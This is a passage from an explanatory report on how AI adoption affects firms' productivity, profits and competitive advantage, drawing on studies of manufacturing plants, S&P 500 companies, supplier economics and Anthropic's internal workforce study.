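The firms followed from 2012 to 2017 show a similar divide on a much smaller scale. By the study's estimates, AI helped very young firms from the start, but its effect was negative for firms older than about 13 years. Many young firms may therefore have no initial dip, which fits the quick gains in the start-up experiment.

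Old plants appear to have abandoned management habits that had served them well. In one example of such habits, workers at a US car factory wrote problems on a whiteboard, and engineers used the notes to improve the whole line. At old plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced the use of structured management practices by 0.83 standard deviations. The biggest declines were in the number of ordinary employees who reviewed their plant's performance figures or knew its production targets. This would make sense if the plants had handed monitoring to an AI system and stopped asking the people who understood the machines.

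McElheran and colleagues estimate that the lapse in management alone would cut productivity by about 32 per cent, and conclude that it explains roughly half of the 68 per cent loss. But percentage losses compound, so a plant that has lost 32 per cent of its productivity must lose another 53 per cent of what is left for a total loss of 68 per cent. The lapse therefore explains closer to a third. The rest may reflect other experience that the plant lost, or costs unrelated to management.

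Firms that aimed to grow through new products and new markets also lost significantly less than others between 2012 and 2017, while firms that emphasized low costs did not. This gives some support to the thesis that AI does more for companies that use it to grow, although firms with a growth strategy may differ from the rest in other ways.

Some benefits of AI appeared at plants that had not adopted it. In companies with several plants, output per worker at these plants was about 40 per cent higher when their sister plants used more AI, possibly because the plants shared what they learned. A company that judged AI only by results at the plant that installed it would miss this gain.

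### Recovery among the survivors

Firms that used more AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Where AI use was one standard deviation higher, employment grew by 0.8 per cent more, revenue by 0.5 per cent more and output per worker by 0.3 per cent more. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 per cent over the same period, so these firms' early job losses did not last, on average.

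The direction fits the J-curve, but the recovery is small. The gain of 0.3 per cent makes up less than a fifth of the earlier loss of about 2 per cent, though this comparison is rough because only the loss figure is adjusted for equipment. The study does not show that the average adopter has recovered to where it would have been without AI. McElheran and colleagues could not locate the turning point because they do not know when each firm adopted AI and their performance data end in 2022.

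The growth figures also leave out firms that closed before 2021. Suppose ten companies each produce 100 units a year and AI reduces this to 90. Three of them close, and the other seven recover to 108. The survivors have grown by 20 per cent since the dip and are 8 per cent above their starting point, but the original ten now produce 756 units in total instead of 1,000. Companies without AI close too, so comparing them with adopters is misleading only if AI made closure more likely, or if closures removed more of the weak firms among adopters than among the rest. The researchers acknowledge that the long-run results are probably too favourable.

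### Profit margins at large companies

More recent evidence from outside manufacturing concerns profit. In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) studied 510 large US companies from 2016 to 2025. They took the paragraphs that mention AI from each company's annual report to the financial regulator, in which the law forbids materially misleading statements, and had the AI model GPT-5-mini score the company's adoption from 1 to 5. In 2025, 11 per cent of the companies scored 5 and another 10 per cent scored 4, and two-thirds of these were technology companies.

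The table compares companies at each stage with those that scored 1, meaning they gave no evidence of using AI. The comparison adjusts for lasting differences between companies and for events that affected all of them in a given year. Asterisks mark differences that would arise by chance less than 5 per cent of the time.

| Score | Profit margin, all companies | Profit margin, outside technology | Revenue per employee, all companies |
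|---|---|---|---|
| 2: exploring AI | −1.1 points | −1.7 points | −4%* |
| 3: AI in some products or operations | −1.7 points | −2.7 points* | −5%* |
| 4: AI in production, with financial results expected | +2.8 points | +2.4 points | −3% |
| 5: AI deeply integrated | +5.7 points* | +12.6 points* | −3% |

Yu and colleagues summarise this as profit margins 1 to 3 percentage points lower early in adoption and about 6 points higher with deep integration. For a company with $1 billion in sales and a 10 per cent margin, a margin 2 points lower would cut profit by a fifth, from $100 million to $80 million.

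The evidence for the dip is weaker than the evidence for the later gain. The dip is statistically significant only outside technology, and it is no longer significant when the researchers also control for events that affected a particular sector in a particular year. Technology companies had somewhat higher margins at every stage of adoption, with no dip. The large gain outside technology comes from only 19 companies.

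Revenue per employee does not follow a J-curve either. Yu and colleagues report no significant link between adoption and productivity. Their figures show no gain in revenue per employee at any stage, and a significant drop at the two early stages. If profit rises with deep integration but revenue per employee does not, the extra profit may come from lower spending on things other than staff, or from causes unrelated to AI.

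The scores are a reasonable guide to AI use in whole industries. They correlate well with a Census Bureau survey of AI use and with data on what businesses spend on AI. A single company's score partly reflects what the company chooses to write. Boeing's score rose to 3 in 2019 and dropped back to 1 the next year, and Apple, which sells phones with AI features, scored 1 throughout.

The scale is also partly circular, because a score of 5 requires AI to be "a core component of the firm's strategy and financial performance". A company whose AI projects failed would probably not describe them that way, and would stay at 2 or 3. Successful companies would therefore score high and unsuccessful ones lower, which would produce a J-curve even if no company ever moved between the groups. Profitable companies can also afford more AI. Yu and colleagues stress that their results are correlations and do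 not show what AI caused.

*The Innovation Tax* (2026) uses the term "J-curve" even more loosely. It reports one among US banks, defining adoption as the first mention of generative AI in a bank's filings. The banks' relative performance declined before the quarter of that first mention and improved sharply during it. It seems unlikely that AI raised profits so quickly. Banks may prefer to announce new technology when business is picking up.

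### How long executives say it takes

Surveys of executives give a rough idea of how long companies wait for a return on AI. Deloitte surveyed 1,854 senior executives in 14 countries in Europe and the Middle East between 15 August and 5 September 2025, and found that payback typically took two to four years. Just 6 per cent of respondents had recovered the cost within a year, and the share was still only 13 per cent for the projects that went best. By comparison, companies normally expect a technology investment to pay for itself in seven to 12 months.

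Yearly profit recovers before a project has repaid its cost. In the earlier example, an insurer spends $8 million a year on a redesign for two years and then earns $15 million a year from it. Its yearly profit passes the old level in the third year, but it recovers the full $16 million only at the start of the fourth. An executive who reports a three-year payback may therefore have seen results improve well before then. A three-year payback also does not prove that performance fell, because a project can take that long to repay its cost without disrupting anything.

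The executives were often unsure how much AI had contributed. Companies tended to introduce it along with better data, reorganised teams or other changes, and one executive at an energy or industrial company said they had managed only a "ballpark estimate" of the benefits. The survey included only organisations that used AI daily, so it left out companies that had tried it and given up. More ambitious projects may also take longer to produce a return. Among organisations using AI agents, 10 per cent reported a significant return so far, half expected one within three years and a third expected one in three to five years.

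### What would count against the J-curve?

An early fall in performance is consistent with both a J-curve and a bad investment. In *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms*, Choo (2026) reviews research on innovation and warns that "delayed gains cannot be assumed" when early performance is weak. Because the J-curve theory does not specify when gains should arrive, it is difficult to disprove a manager's claim that a failing AI project will produce them later.

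Researchers could test the theory by following companies from the date they adopted AI, including those that later close, to see whether they overtake similar companies that did not adopt it. If most adopters were still behind after the five to seven years that computers took to produce gains, that would be strong evidence against a general J-curve. Nam's study of South Korean firms comes closest to this test. It found no significant fall or rise in the first five years.

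Companies may instead gain from the start. Agyekum cites a study of German firms in which those that used AI were more productive. The theory could still hold if those firms had adopted AI long before the study or had little to reorganise. But if companies that changed their processes extensively had no initial dip in productivity, the theory would be wrong about the effects of reorganisation.

The theory also predicts that companies that invest more in reorganisation will fall further at first and gain more later. If companies that only sped up existing tasks did just as well in the long run, the intangible investment would not have been worth making. None of the studies of AI has tested this prediction, because none measures how much each company spent on reorganisation.

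Better tests may come from Canada. Agyekum has designed tests that rank companies by the share of their payroll that, before ChatGPT's release, went to occupations whose work generative AI can do. This would avoid comparing companies that chose AI with companies that did not. The tests are meant to detect an early dip, a later rise and a point at which the gains level off. So far Agyekum has run them only on 20,000 simulated companies, to check that they can find a known pattern.

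A company can look for signs of progress in a redesign before its profits recover. At the insurer, queues should shorten and more claims should go through without a manager's signature well before profit rises. If neither has happened after a year or so, the project is probably not working, and the insurer has reason to stop or change it.

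## Which companies gain an advantage that lasts?

The companies that gained most from AI in the 2010s were already large, and they grew mainly by launching new products. Nobody yet knows whether today's AI gives any company a lasting lead, because few have used it for long enough. In theory, a company keeps the gain from AI only until its rivals match what it has done, and then most of the benefit goes to customers. A redesigned process should take longer to copy than a drafting assistant, but it is also harder to get right the first time, for the same reasons.

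### Higher productivity without higher profit

Suppose many similar insurers each charge $500 for a home policy that costs them $475 to provide. The remaining $25 gives their investors only a normal return. One insurer then redesigns its claims process and cuts its cost per policy to $450.

| Per policy | Before | One insurer has redesigned | Nearly all have redesigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $500 | $475 |
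| Profit of the first insurer to redesign | $25 | $50 | $25 |
| Profit of an insurer that never redesigns | $25 | $25 | $0 |

The first insurer to redesign doubles its profit while it is the only one. Once its rivals have the same costs, they cut prices to win customers until profit is back at $25. All the insurers are more productive, but only their customers are better off. An insurer that refused to redesign would now earn nothing, so the redesign was necessary even though it gave no lasting advantage.

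Hitt and Brynjolfsson (1996), in *Productivity, business profitability, and consumer surplus*, found that investment in computers raised productivity at 370 large firms and created substantial value for consumers, but did not bring the firms above-normal profits.

*The Three Faces of IT Value* (Hitt and Brynjolfsson, 1994), the conference version of the research, tested this on data from 1988 to 1992. To measure productivity, Hitt and Brynjolfsson estimated how much output rose with a firm's stock of computers, after allowing for its other equipment and its labour. Computers more than paid for themselves, even assuming that owning one cost 34 per cent of its value each year. But they found no clear connection between computers and profits or share prices.

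The benefit to consumers is the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. Economists can estimate it for computers because the price of computing fell by roughly 20 per cent a year, and how many more computers companies bought at each lower price indicates how much those computers were worth to them. *The Contribution of Information Technology to Consumer Welfare* used this approach to estimate that spending on information technology (IT) created $50 billion to $70 billion of net value in the United States in 1987.

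However, the method measures what computers were worth to the companies that bought them. It counts this as a benefit to consumers on the theory that competitive industries pass such gains on, so it partly assumes what needs testing. The failure to find an effect on profits doesn't depend on this assumption, but profits vary for so many reasons that a modest effect could have gone unnoticed. The result is also an average, so some firms may have used their computers to take business from others that spent just as much.

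Hitt and Brynjolfsson note that companies can earn more than a normal return only where something keeps competitors out, such as patents, economies of scale or the effort customers need to compare products. Computers could strengthen or weaken such barriers, and so could AI. An insurer's profit from AI therefore depends partly on the market it was already in.

### When everyone can buy the same AI

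The business writer Nicholas Carr is the best-known sceptic about technology as a source of advantage. In *IT Doesn't Matter*, published in Harvard Business Review in 2003, he argued that IT was becoming like electricity or the railways, which gave some companies an edge until every company had access to them. He advised companies to spend less on IT and let others go first. The consultants Bina and Stern think AI is following the same path much faster.

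If Carr is right about AI, a company that waits while others make the expensive mistakes may be serving its owners well, which would weaken the charge of short-termism.

Wingate, Burns and Barney argued in MIT Sloan Management Review that AI in particular won't give a company a lasting advantage. They considered each reason a company might expect to have better AI than its rivals, and judged that none would last, because researchers publish their algorithms, universities are training more specialists, hardware keeps getting cheaper, and small models soon match the large ones of a few years earlier. In the University of Utah's *Don't look to AI for a competitive advantage*, Barney adds that AI won't set any firm apart because every firm will have to respond to it.

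Wingate, Burns and Barney give the example of start-ups that offer therapy by chatbot. All build on similar models from the same few suppliers, so their chatbots end up about equally good. One start-up may lead for a while because it has written better instructions or tested more carefully, but the others catch up. The eventual winner might be the company with the best way of reaching patients, an advantage that has little to do with AI. The researchers call such remaining differences "residual heterogeneity".

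Their list of technologies now open to everyone includes semiconductor factories, but only a handful of companies can make the most advanced chips. They also wrote when GPT-4 was a leading model, and saw human creativity as a source of lasting advantage partly because AI was poor at producing anything really new. AI has since become much better at this, so creativity may be a less secure advantage than they thought.

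Wingate, Burns and Barney's main point still holds for any AI that a company can rent. But it concerns the AI itself, and they accept that companies can differ in how they use it. They therefore disagree with supporters of redesign less than the title of their paper suggests. The remaining dispute is whether rivals can copy a way of working as easily as they can buy software.

### Barney's tests

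Barney argued in *Firm Resources and Sustained Competitive Advantage* (1991), one of the most influential articles on business strategy, that a resource can give a company a lasting advantage only if it is valuable, rare and hard to imitate. Rivals must also be unable to get the same result with a substitute.

He gave three reasons why a resource might be hard to imitate. The company may have acquired it in circumstances that nobody can repeat, for example by buying land before a city grew around it. Outsiders, and sometimes the company itself, may not know what causes its success. Or the resource may consist of relationships, such as trust between departments, that no manager can create by order.

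Applied to the hypothetical insurer, the tests give different answers for different resources.

| Resource | Valuable? | Rare? | Hard to imitate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting assistant from a software firm | Yes | No | No |
| Records of past claims | Yes, mostly for unusual claims | Only if rivals have far fewer | Yes, but rivals may find a substitute |
| Staff whom managers trust to settle claims alone | Yes | Perhaps | Yes, because training and trust take years |
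| Redesigned claims process | Yes, if it works | At first | Depends on how its parts fit together |

A resource can pass the first two tests for years before failing the third, so a company may earn a lot from it without having a lasting advantage.

### Copying ten changes at once

The usual reply to the sceptics is that a rival can copy one change easily but will struggle to copy many that depend on each other. Michael Porter of Harvard Business School made this argument in *What Is Strategy?* (1996), with simple arithmetic. If a rival has probability p of copying each change correctly, and its successes are independent, it copies all n correctly with probability pⁿ.

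If p is 0.9, a rival succeeds 90 per cent of the time when the redesign consists of one change, 35 per cent when it consists of ten, and 12 per cent when it consists of twenty. The insurer's redesign could easily involve ten changes, including new limits on what staff may approve, new training, a different payment system and different fraud checks.

The assumption of independence matters a lot. A rival that copies one change well probably has good managers, so it is more likely to copy the next one well. Suppose half of all rivals copy each change correctly 99 per cent of the time and the other half 81 per cent, so that the average is still 90. The table compares this with Porter's assumption and with a case in which every rival notices its mistakes and gets a second attempt at each change.

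| Number of changes | Independent, 90% each | Half of rivals skilled, half not | Second attempt at each change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 99% |
| 10 | 35% | 51% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 42% | 82% |

The second attempt makes the largest difference. Real companies can try many times, so if mistakes were easy to find, even a redesign with twenty parts would protect a company's advantage only briefly.

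The chance of being copied also rises with the number of rivals. If ten rivals each have an independent 12 per cent chance of copying all twenty changes, there is a 73 per cent chance that at least one will succeed. The insurer would still be ahead of most competitors, but one imitator with enough capital could start to push prices down.

Jan Rivkin's *Imitation of Complex Strategies* (2000) gives a better reason to think that copying is hard. In his model, the value of each choice a company makes depends on its other choices. A rival that improves one thing at a time can reach a point where no single change helps, even though a very different combination would be much better. A rival that copies the leader instead may lose a lot from a few small errors. Because the choices interact, it also can't easily tell which ones it got wrong, so a second attempt helps less.

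Some evidence suggests that a partial copy can be worse than none. Brynjolfsson and Hitt, in *Beyond the productivity paradox*, reported that firms that combined IT with decentralised work practices were about 5 per cent more productive than firms that did neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how they worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none. A rival insurer that installed AI to assess photographs but still sent every claim to a manager might similarly pay for the AI and save no time.

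Interlocking changes protect the companies that succeed with them, but also give other companies a good reason not to try. If a redesign needs ten changes and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the first company to attempt it, like any imitator, has only a 35 per cent chance of getting all ten right. Its odds may be even worse than an imitator's, because imitators have an example to follow.

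### What employees take with them

A rival can also hire the people who made the redesign work. *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) uses more than 460 million job records from 2010 to 2023 to track AI specialists as they moved among some 16,000 US companies. Companies became more productive when they hired from firms that had invested in AI. After adjusting for the number of workers involved, the benefit was two to three times as large as the equivalent for older kinds of IT.

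New employees brought large gains if they came from "flat" firms, which have few layers of management, or "lean" firms, which build quick prototypes and test them on customers. Hiring from other firms brought little benefit. Wang and colleagues think this is because specialists in flat and lean firms work closely with the people who use their AI, and so learn how to make it useful as well as how to build it.

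Companies that invest in AI tend to become flatter. *Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2023) found that these companies' share of junior workers rose while their shares of middle managers and senior staff fell. So the companies that learn most from AI may also be the ones whose knowledge is most useful to a competitor.

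Losing employees to other companies would shorten a company's lead but not necessarily end it. Wang and colleagues measured what the new employers gained. A company can stay ahead if it keeps learning faster than its former employees can spread what they knew when they left. A specialist who leaves an insurer also can't take its repair contracts or its managers' willingness to give up sign-off.

### Who grew with AI in the 2010s

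Theory alone cannot show how much these barriers protect companies. The most detailed evidence on which companies gained from AI comes from Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*. They searched employees' CVs for AI skills to estimate the share of each company's staff who worked on AI, then compared the change in that share between 2010 and 2018 with the company's growth. The main analysis covers 1,052 listed US companies outside the technology sector.

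| Change from 2010 to 2018 | Difference for each standard deviation of extra growth in AI staff |
|---|---|
| Sales | 19.5% higher |
| Employment | 18.1% higher |
| Market value | 22.3% higher |
| Trademarks | about 13% more |
| Patents on products | about 23% more |
| Patents on processes | no significant difference |
| Sales per worker | no significant difference |
| Total factor productivity | no significant difference |

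The extra sales growth is about 2 per cent a year. Companies register trademarks when they are ready to sell something new, so the trademarks and product patents suggest that AI helped the companies studied to develop new products. Operating costs rose about as fast as sales, and Babina and colleagues found no change in markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of making it, so the companies grew without becoming more efficient or earning more on each sale.

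This evidence is mixed for the thesis that only deeper uses of AI bring lasting advantage. It supports using AI to offer new products, but it does not support the idea that redesigned processes are what set companies apart. However, process patents are an imperfect measure of redesign, because a company is unlikely to patent a decision to let claims staff approve small payments.

Several results count against the idea that companies invested in AI because they were already growing fast and could afford more specialists. Companies that invested in AI were not growing unusually fast beforehand, and their sales began to rise only two to three years afterwards. Babina and colleagues also looked at companies that, before 2010, had recruited from universities strong in AI research. When demand for AI specialists took off, these companies found it easier to hire them, for reasons that had little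 to do with their own prospects, and they also grew faster.

The gains went almost entirely to larger companies. Among the smallest third in each sector, extra AI staff made no difference to sales once the researchers allowed for other characteristics. Each standard-deviation increase in AI staff raised sales by about 18 per cent in the middle third and about 20 per cent in the largest third. Removing the very largest companies hardly changed the overall result. Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated, with the largest company's share of sales rising by an extra 1.4 percentage points.

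In a review of this research, Choo cautions that an adopter may grow by taking customers from competitors rather than by expanding the market. But sales rose in industries that invested more in AI, which suggests that adopters did more than take business from others in the same industry. A single company's owners benefit from new customers whether or not they come from a rival.

In these results, after a year of unusually high investment in AI staff, a company's sales settled 1.5 to 2 per cent above where they would otherwise have been. The gain was still there five years later, so rivals had not competed it away.

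But AI specialists were scarce in the 2010s, and a company had to employ them to get much out of the technology. It can now rent a much more capable system by the month. AI mostly no longer passes Barney's test of rarity, as it would have then, so a newer study might find a shorter-lived advantage.

### Adopters since ChatGPT

More recent adopters were also ahead before they started. Chatterji and colleagues compared listed US companies that bought the business version of ChatGPT with those that did not. In 2024 the median buyer had revenue of $2,275 million, compared with $210 million for the median non-buyer, and its stock market value was about 16 times as high.

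The buyers had also spent more in earlier years on research and on the expense category that includes management, marketing and training. Both are rough measures of intangible investment. Some non-buyers will have used AI from other suppliers, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

*Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds that, among firms whose work generative AI could affect, those that had recruited for more technical skill and managerial capacity in 2022 were more likely to adopt the technology afterwards. If the ability to use AI depends on what a company has already built, a rival that starts to catch up today would have to develop that skill and capacity as well as buy access to AI.

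Comparing adopters with all other companies will therefore tend to make advantages that the adopters already had look like effects of AI. To address this, Rice and Guerrini (2026), in *Corporate AI Adoption and Firm-level Outcomes*, matched 1,296 listed companies around the world that had adopted AI with non-adopters of similar size, profitability and recent growth. They used transcripts of earnings calls to identify adopters, which they defined as companies that reported using AI in at least two consecutive quarters.

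Before ChatGPT's release, adopters' revenue grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than that of matched companies. Since then, their revenue has grown at about the same pace, but their employment has grown about 0.7 points a year more slowly.

After ChatGPT's release, AI adopters' operating margins before depreciation were about 2 percentage points higher than those of matched firms. This is weak evidence that AI raised profits, because the difference is only marginally significant and the two groups' margins had already diverged before the adopters took up AI.

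These findings seem to contradict those of Babina and colleagues, who found faster growth over some of the same years. The results may differ because the researchers counted different things. Hiring AI specialists is a substantial commitment, but a company can mention AI to investors for two quarters without having done much with it.

Other research since ChatGPT's release also finds that the gains go to companies that invest heavily. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) linked the AI spending of 21,559 US firms to their employment records. The heaviest spenders increased employment by roughly 10 per cent after adopting AI, while light spenders saw no significant change. Two of the three researchers work for Ramp, the payments company that supplied the spending data. Employment growth isn't the same as profit growth, and a company that expects to expand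 may spend more on AI for that reason.

Morse and Nain (2026) did find that profits grew along with output at firms whose innovations drew on AI. Unlike Babina and colleagues, they found that both new processes and new products contributed to the growth. This is more encouraging for process redesign, but growing profits do not show that rivals have tried and failed to copy these firms.

The same question remains open for the large US companies with the deepest AI adoption and the highest profit margins. Yu and colleagues found that investors also valued these companies more highly relative to their assets. Investors may expect the advantage to last, or they may have paid high prices for companies with good prospects that also happened to use AI.

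### Do leaders stay ahead?

Older business software has been in use long enough to provide some evidence on whether an advantage lasts. In *Investing in the IT That Makes a Competitive Difference* (2008), Andrew McAfee and Erik Brynjolfsson argued that Carr had overlooked what companies do with software. A company that finds a better process can build it into its systems and repeat it at every branch.

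One of their cases was the US pharmacy chain CVS. Its shops used to check a customer's insurance late in the process, so staff often found problems only when the customer was about to collect the medicine. CVS moved the check to when the customer handed in the prescription, and used its software to introduce the new sequence at thousands of shops within about a year. Any rival could see what CVS had done, but a chain without a common system would have had to retrain its shops one by one, and an independent pharmacy would have gained from the change at only one shop.

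McAfee and Brynjolfsson found that, from the mid-1990s, industries that relied heavily on IT became more concentrated and the gap between their best and worst performers widened. Companies in those industries also overtook one another more often, so although software had increased the rewards of leading, leaders could still lose their position.

By contrast, James Bessen and his co-authors found in *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2020) that after about 2000 rivals became less likely to displace the leading firms in an industry. They linked this to the leaders' own investment in intangibles, especially software. Bessen argues that large companies build complicated systems for their own use that smaller ones cannot afford and that no supplier sells. This would explain why cheap, widely available software did not put companies on an equal footing, as Carr had expected it to.

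The link to software is a correlation, and leaders who feel secure for other reasons may find it easier to pay for large systems. The research also covers the years before generative AI. But it suggests that Carr's argument applies best to technology in the form suppliers sell it. A company that combines rented AI with a large system of its own may be harder for competitors to match, at least while such systems remain expensive to build.

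### Data and customers

Companies often cite their data as an advantage that rivals cannot buy. A pharmaceutical company with a large private collection of tested molecules, for example, can train AI on results its competitors have never seen. Babina and colleagues think data may explain why large firms gained most from AI, since a firm with more customers automatically collects more information.

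Wingate, Burns and Barney call private data perhaps the strongest protection a company has against competitors, but they expect that protection to weaken. General models already contain so much knowledge that developers need only a little extra data to adapt them to a company's particular task. Developers can also increasingly use artificial data in place of real data.

A larger company's extra data helps it mainly to predict rare cases, which can be expensive. If 2 per cent of home claims are fraudulent, an insurer with 10,000 past claims can estimate that rate with a typical error of 0.14 percentage points, and one with 100,000 claims can estimate it with an error of 0.04 points. The larger insurer's estimate is three times as precise, but both are good enough for most decisions. For a type of fraud that occurs once in 5,000 claims, however, the smaller insurer has about two examples to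 learn from and the larger one has about 20.

Governments can also change who controls data. Babina and colleagues cite evidence from financial services that giving customers the right to share their records encourages new firms to enter. A bank's data advantage may therefore last only as long as the law allows it to keep those records to itself.

Customer relationships may protect a company better than data does. A household that trusts its insurer, or does not want to compare policies, will stay even when a rival is slightly cheaper. McKinsey Quarterly recommends building AI into customers' routines so that they have less reason to leave, but warns that AI agents could make leaving much easier. About a third of the world's $70 trillion in consumer bank deposits earns almost no interest, partly because people do not bother to move it. McKinsey estimates that banks' profits from deposits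 could fall by a fifth or more if agents moved 5 to 10 per cent of that money to the best available rates.

That is a consultancy's projection, and customers may be slow to let software move their savings. But it shows how AI could take away an advantage that had nothing to do with AI. An insurer that has relied on customers not bothering to switch would be more exposed than one that pays claims quickly.

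### What the AI suppliers keep

Some of the gain may go to the supplier of the AI rather than to the company that uses it or that company's customers. Suppose AI saves an insurer $15 on each claim. If only one supplier's system is good enough, that supplier can charge almost $15 a claim and the insurer will still buy the system. If several suppliers have systems that work equally well, they will undercut each other until the price is close to their costs. The saving then goes to the insurers, but competition among them may force them to pass it on to policyholders. The gain tends to stay wherever competition in this chain is weakest.

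Cheaper AI does not always help the companies that buy it. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) models a market in which firms pay a supplier to fine-tune its AI (train it further) on their own data, then sell products based on the result. When fine-tuning gets cheaper, each firm pays less for the same amount, but all of them do more of it to keep up with the others. The extra spending on fine-tuning and data preparation can outweigh the saving, so profits may rise or fall. This result is theoretical, and real markets may behave differently.

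A company is more likely to keep the gain if it owns something else that the AI needs to be useful. Choo traces this idea to the economist David Teece, who observed in 1986 that inventors often earn little from their inventions because the profit goes to whoever controls manufacturing or distribution. For example, a household with a burst pipe needs repairs as well as a quick claims decision. An insurer with reliable builders under contract could profit from instant decisions even if every competitor had the same AI, because the competitors would still have to find builders.

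### How long the lead has to last

A redesign can be worth making even if rivals eventually copy it. In the earlier comparison of two plans, cutting costs was worth $24.9 million to the insurer, and the redesign brought in extra profit for eight years. The table shows what the redesign is worth if rivals catch up sooner and competition then ends the extra profit.

| Years of extra profit before rivals catch up | Value of the redesign today, if it is certain to work |
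|---|---|
| 1 | −$2.6 million |
| 2 | $7.6 million |
| 3 | $16.9 million |
| 4 | $25.4 million |
| 8 | $52.3 million |

The redesign has to keep its lead for about four years to match the cost-cutting plan. A shorter lead also raises the chance of success the redesign would need to be the better choice, from 59 per cent with eight years of extra profit to about 82 per cent with five.

These figures are correct only if the insurer's profit would hold steady without a redesign. If its rivals redesign anyway, the insurer's profit will shrink if it does not, as in the price example, and even a short lead may be better than falling behind. But redesign could be worth less if AI helps rivals copy each other faster. A chief executive who expects a lead of only two or three years has a sound reason to take the quick savings, even if the company's owners are patient.

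## Will more capable AI make redesign quick, or unnecessary?

More capable AI should make process redesign quicker, because it can do much of the technical work cheaply. The evidence up to late 2026 does not suggest that it makes redesign unnecessary. Some people expect redesign to matter less because AI agents might take over whole jobs as they stand, or might need only a goal and no description of how the company works. Others think AI might make redesign so cheap that rivals copy it within months, leaving little lasting advantage.

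### Agents that take over a whole job

In an essay on the future of AI, Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, described a "drop-in remote worker". This agent would join a company like a new employee, message colleagues, use the same software as them and work independently for weeks to finish a project. To do this, AI still needed to be able to pick up a company's context, work on long tasks without losing track, and use a computer as a person does.

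Aschenbrenner argued that companies would have to change their workflows to get much out of weaker models, but could put an AI "drop-in worker" straight into an existing job. Companies might still be adapting to the weaker models when drop-in workers arrived, and would then gain a lot at once. If he is right, a manager who puts off a redesign may save the owners money.

The ten-day insurance claim partly supports the argument. Suppose the file waits two days for a clerk, who spends two days writing; two days for the senior assessor, who spends two days reviewing; and one day for the manager, who spends one day approving. An agent with no backlog removes both a person's work and the wait for that person.

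| Jobs that agents take over | Days the claim takes |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| Clerks | 6 |
| Clerks and assessors | 2 |
| Clerks, assessors and managers | Almost none |

The tasks and their order are the same in every row, yet with agents in the first two jobs, the claim already takes less time than under the three-day redesign. Pointless steps also matter less when an agent can do them in a minute.

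But the change in the last row is process redesign as well as replacement. The manager signs so that someone with authority takes responsibility for the payment, and letting AI approve it changes who decides. Until the insurer makes that change, its managers limit how fast it can pay, and they may want more time with each file once no human assessor has seen it.

By mid-2026, drop-in AI workers had not replaced enough people to show up in national figures. Anthropic's chief executive had warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, according to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026). But the company's economist, Peter McCrory, had seen no significant effect on the US labour market, Fortune (2026) reported, and unemployment was 4.2 per cent in June. These figures could miss a small number of successes,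 and they are weak evidence about later models.

AI may already be replacing some outside contractors in this way. Faisal reports that, in Anthropic's interviews at 58 companies, contractors were the first to feel the effects, especially those abroad. The outsourced work that companies cut included software development, customer service and legal work, according to Huxiu. Such work may suit an agent because the company has already separated it from its other work and specified what it wants. But contractors may also have been affected first because ending a contract is easier than dismissing employees.

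Varun Shenoy of the company Long Lake argues in *How Do You Diffuse AI Into the Real World?* (2026) that service companies often find a capable model is not enough, and that they must also change workflows, training and incentives. He advises them to give AI more freedom in stages, starting with an assistant that works alongside a person rather than an unproven AI coworker.

### Anthropic's study of its own workforce

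Anthropic comes closer than most companies to testing the drop-in argument, because its agents already take part in workplace chats and schedule meetings, as Wilmers and colleagues describe in their October 2026 study. But Anthropic is not a typical company. It sells the product it was studying, and it tripled in size in a year, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese account of the study. That growth meant it could use extra output and find new work for people whose tasks disappeared.

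The study's sources included employment records, logs of AI use, calendars and 17 interviews. Agents' total hours first exceeded employees' in March. In August, agents worked six hours for every employee hour, not counting agents that ran on their own. In the research department the ratio was 19 to one, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a Korean summary.

Engineers made 5.1 times as many commits (saved changes to code) as in December 2025. Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not, and found that adopters added much more code afterwards. Engineers deleted or reversed the agents' code no more often than code written by people. But the engineers did not adopt agents at random times, so some may have started when they took on a project that needed a lot of code. The amount of useful software may also have grown less than the number of commits.

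Human attention has become the bottleneck. In *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that about 80 per cent of the time in employees' agent sessions was spent waiting for a person to respond. By the bottleneck formula, sessions would finish only 1.25 times as fast even if the agents worked instantly. In *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, the software engineer Hochstein (2026) notes that the study behind this figure does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs much less than an idle employee, so some of the waiting may do no harm.

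Checking the agents' work is probably a more serious limit. The table gives the study's estimates, as Hochstein reports them, of how long one person reading 250 words a minute would need to read a week's output from their own agents.

| Department | Hours of reading | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
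| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

Much of this output may not need reading, but the agents were little help in deciding which parts do. One engineer complained that the agents made trivial requests as urgently as they reported real emergencies.

People's jobs changed as a result. The share of employees' agent sessions spent managing agents rose from 10 to 22 per cent. The median employee spent 20 per cent more time in meetings than a year earlier, though the company's growth explains part of that. When AI took over writing short texts for the website, the team that had written them moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Employees with at least a year's service were 50 per cent more likely to change department in any given month than in 2025.

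The share of junior staff among new technical hires also fell, from 27 to 9 per cent. In an internal survey in April, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, 华尔街见闻 reports.

This counts against the idea that a company can add capable agents and leave everything else alone. It also suggests that jobs can change within months when a company is growing fast, has few old processes and employs people who want the technology to succeed. An insurer with none of these advantages would probably take longer.

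### Agents that need only a goal

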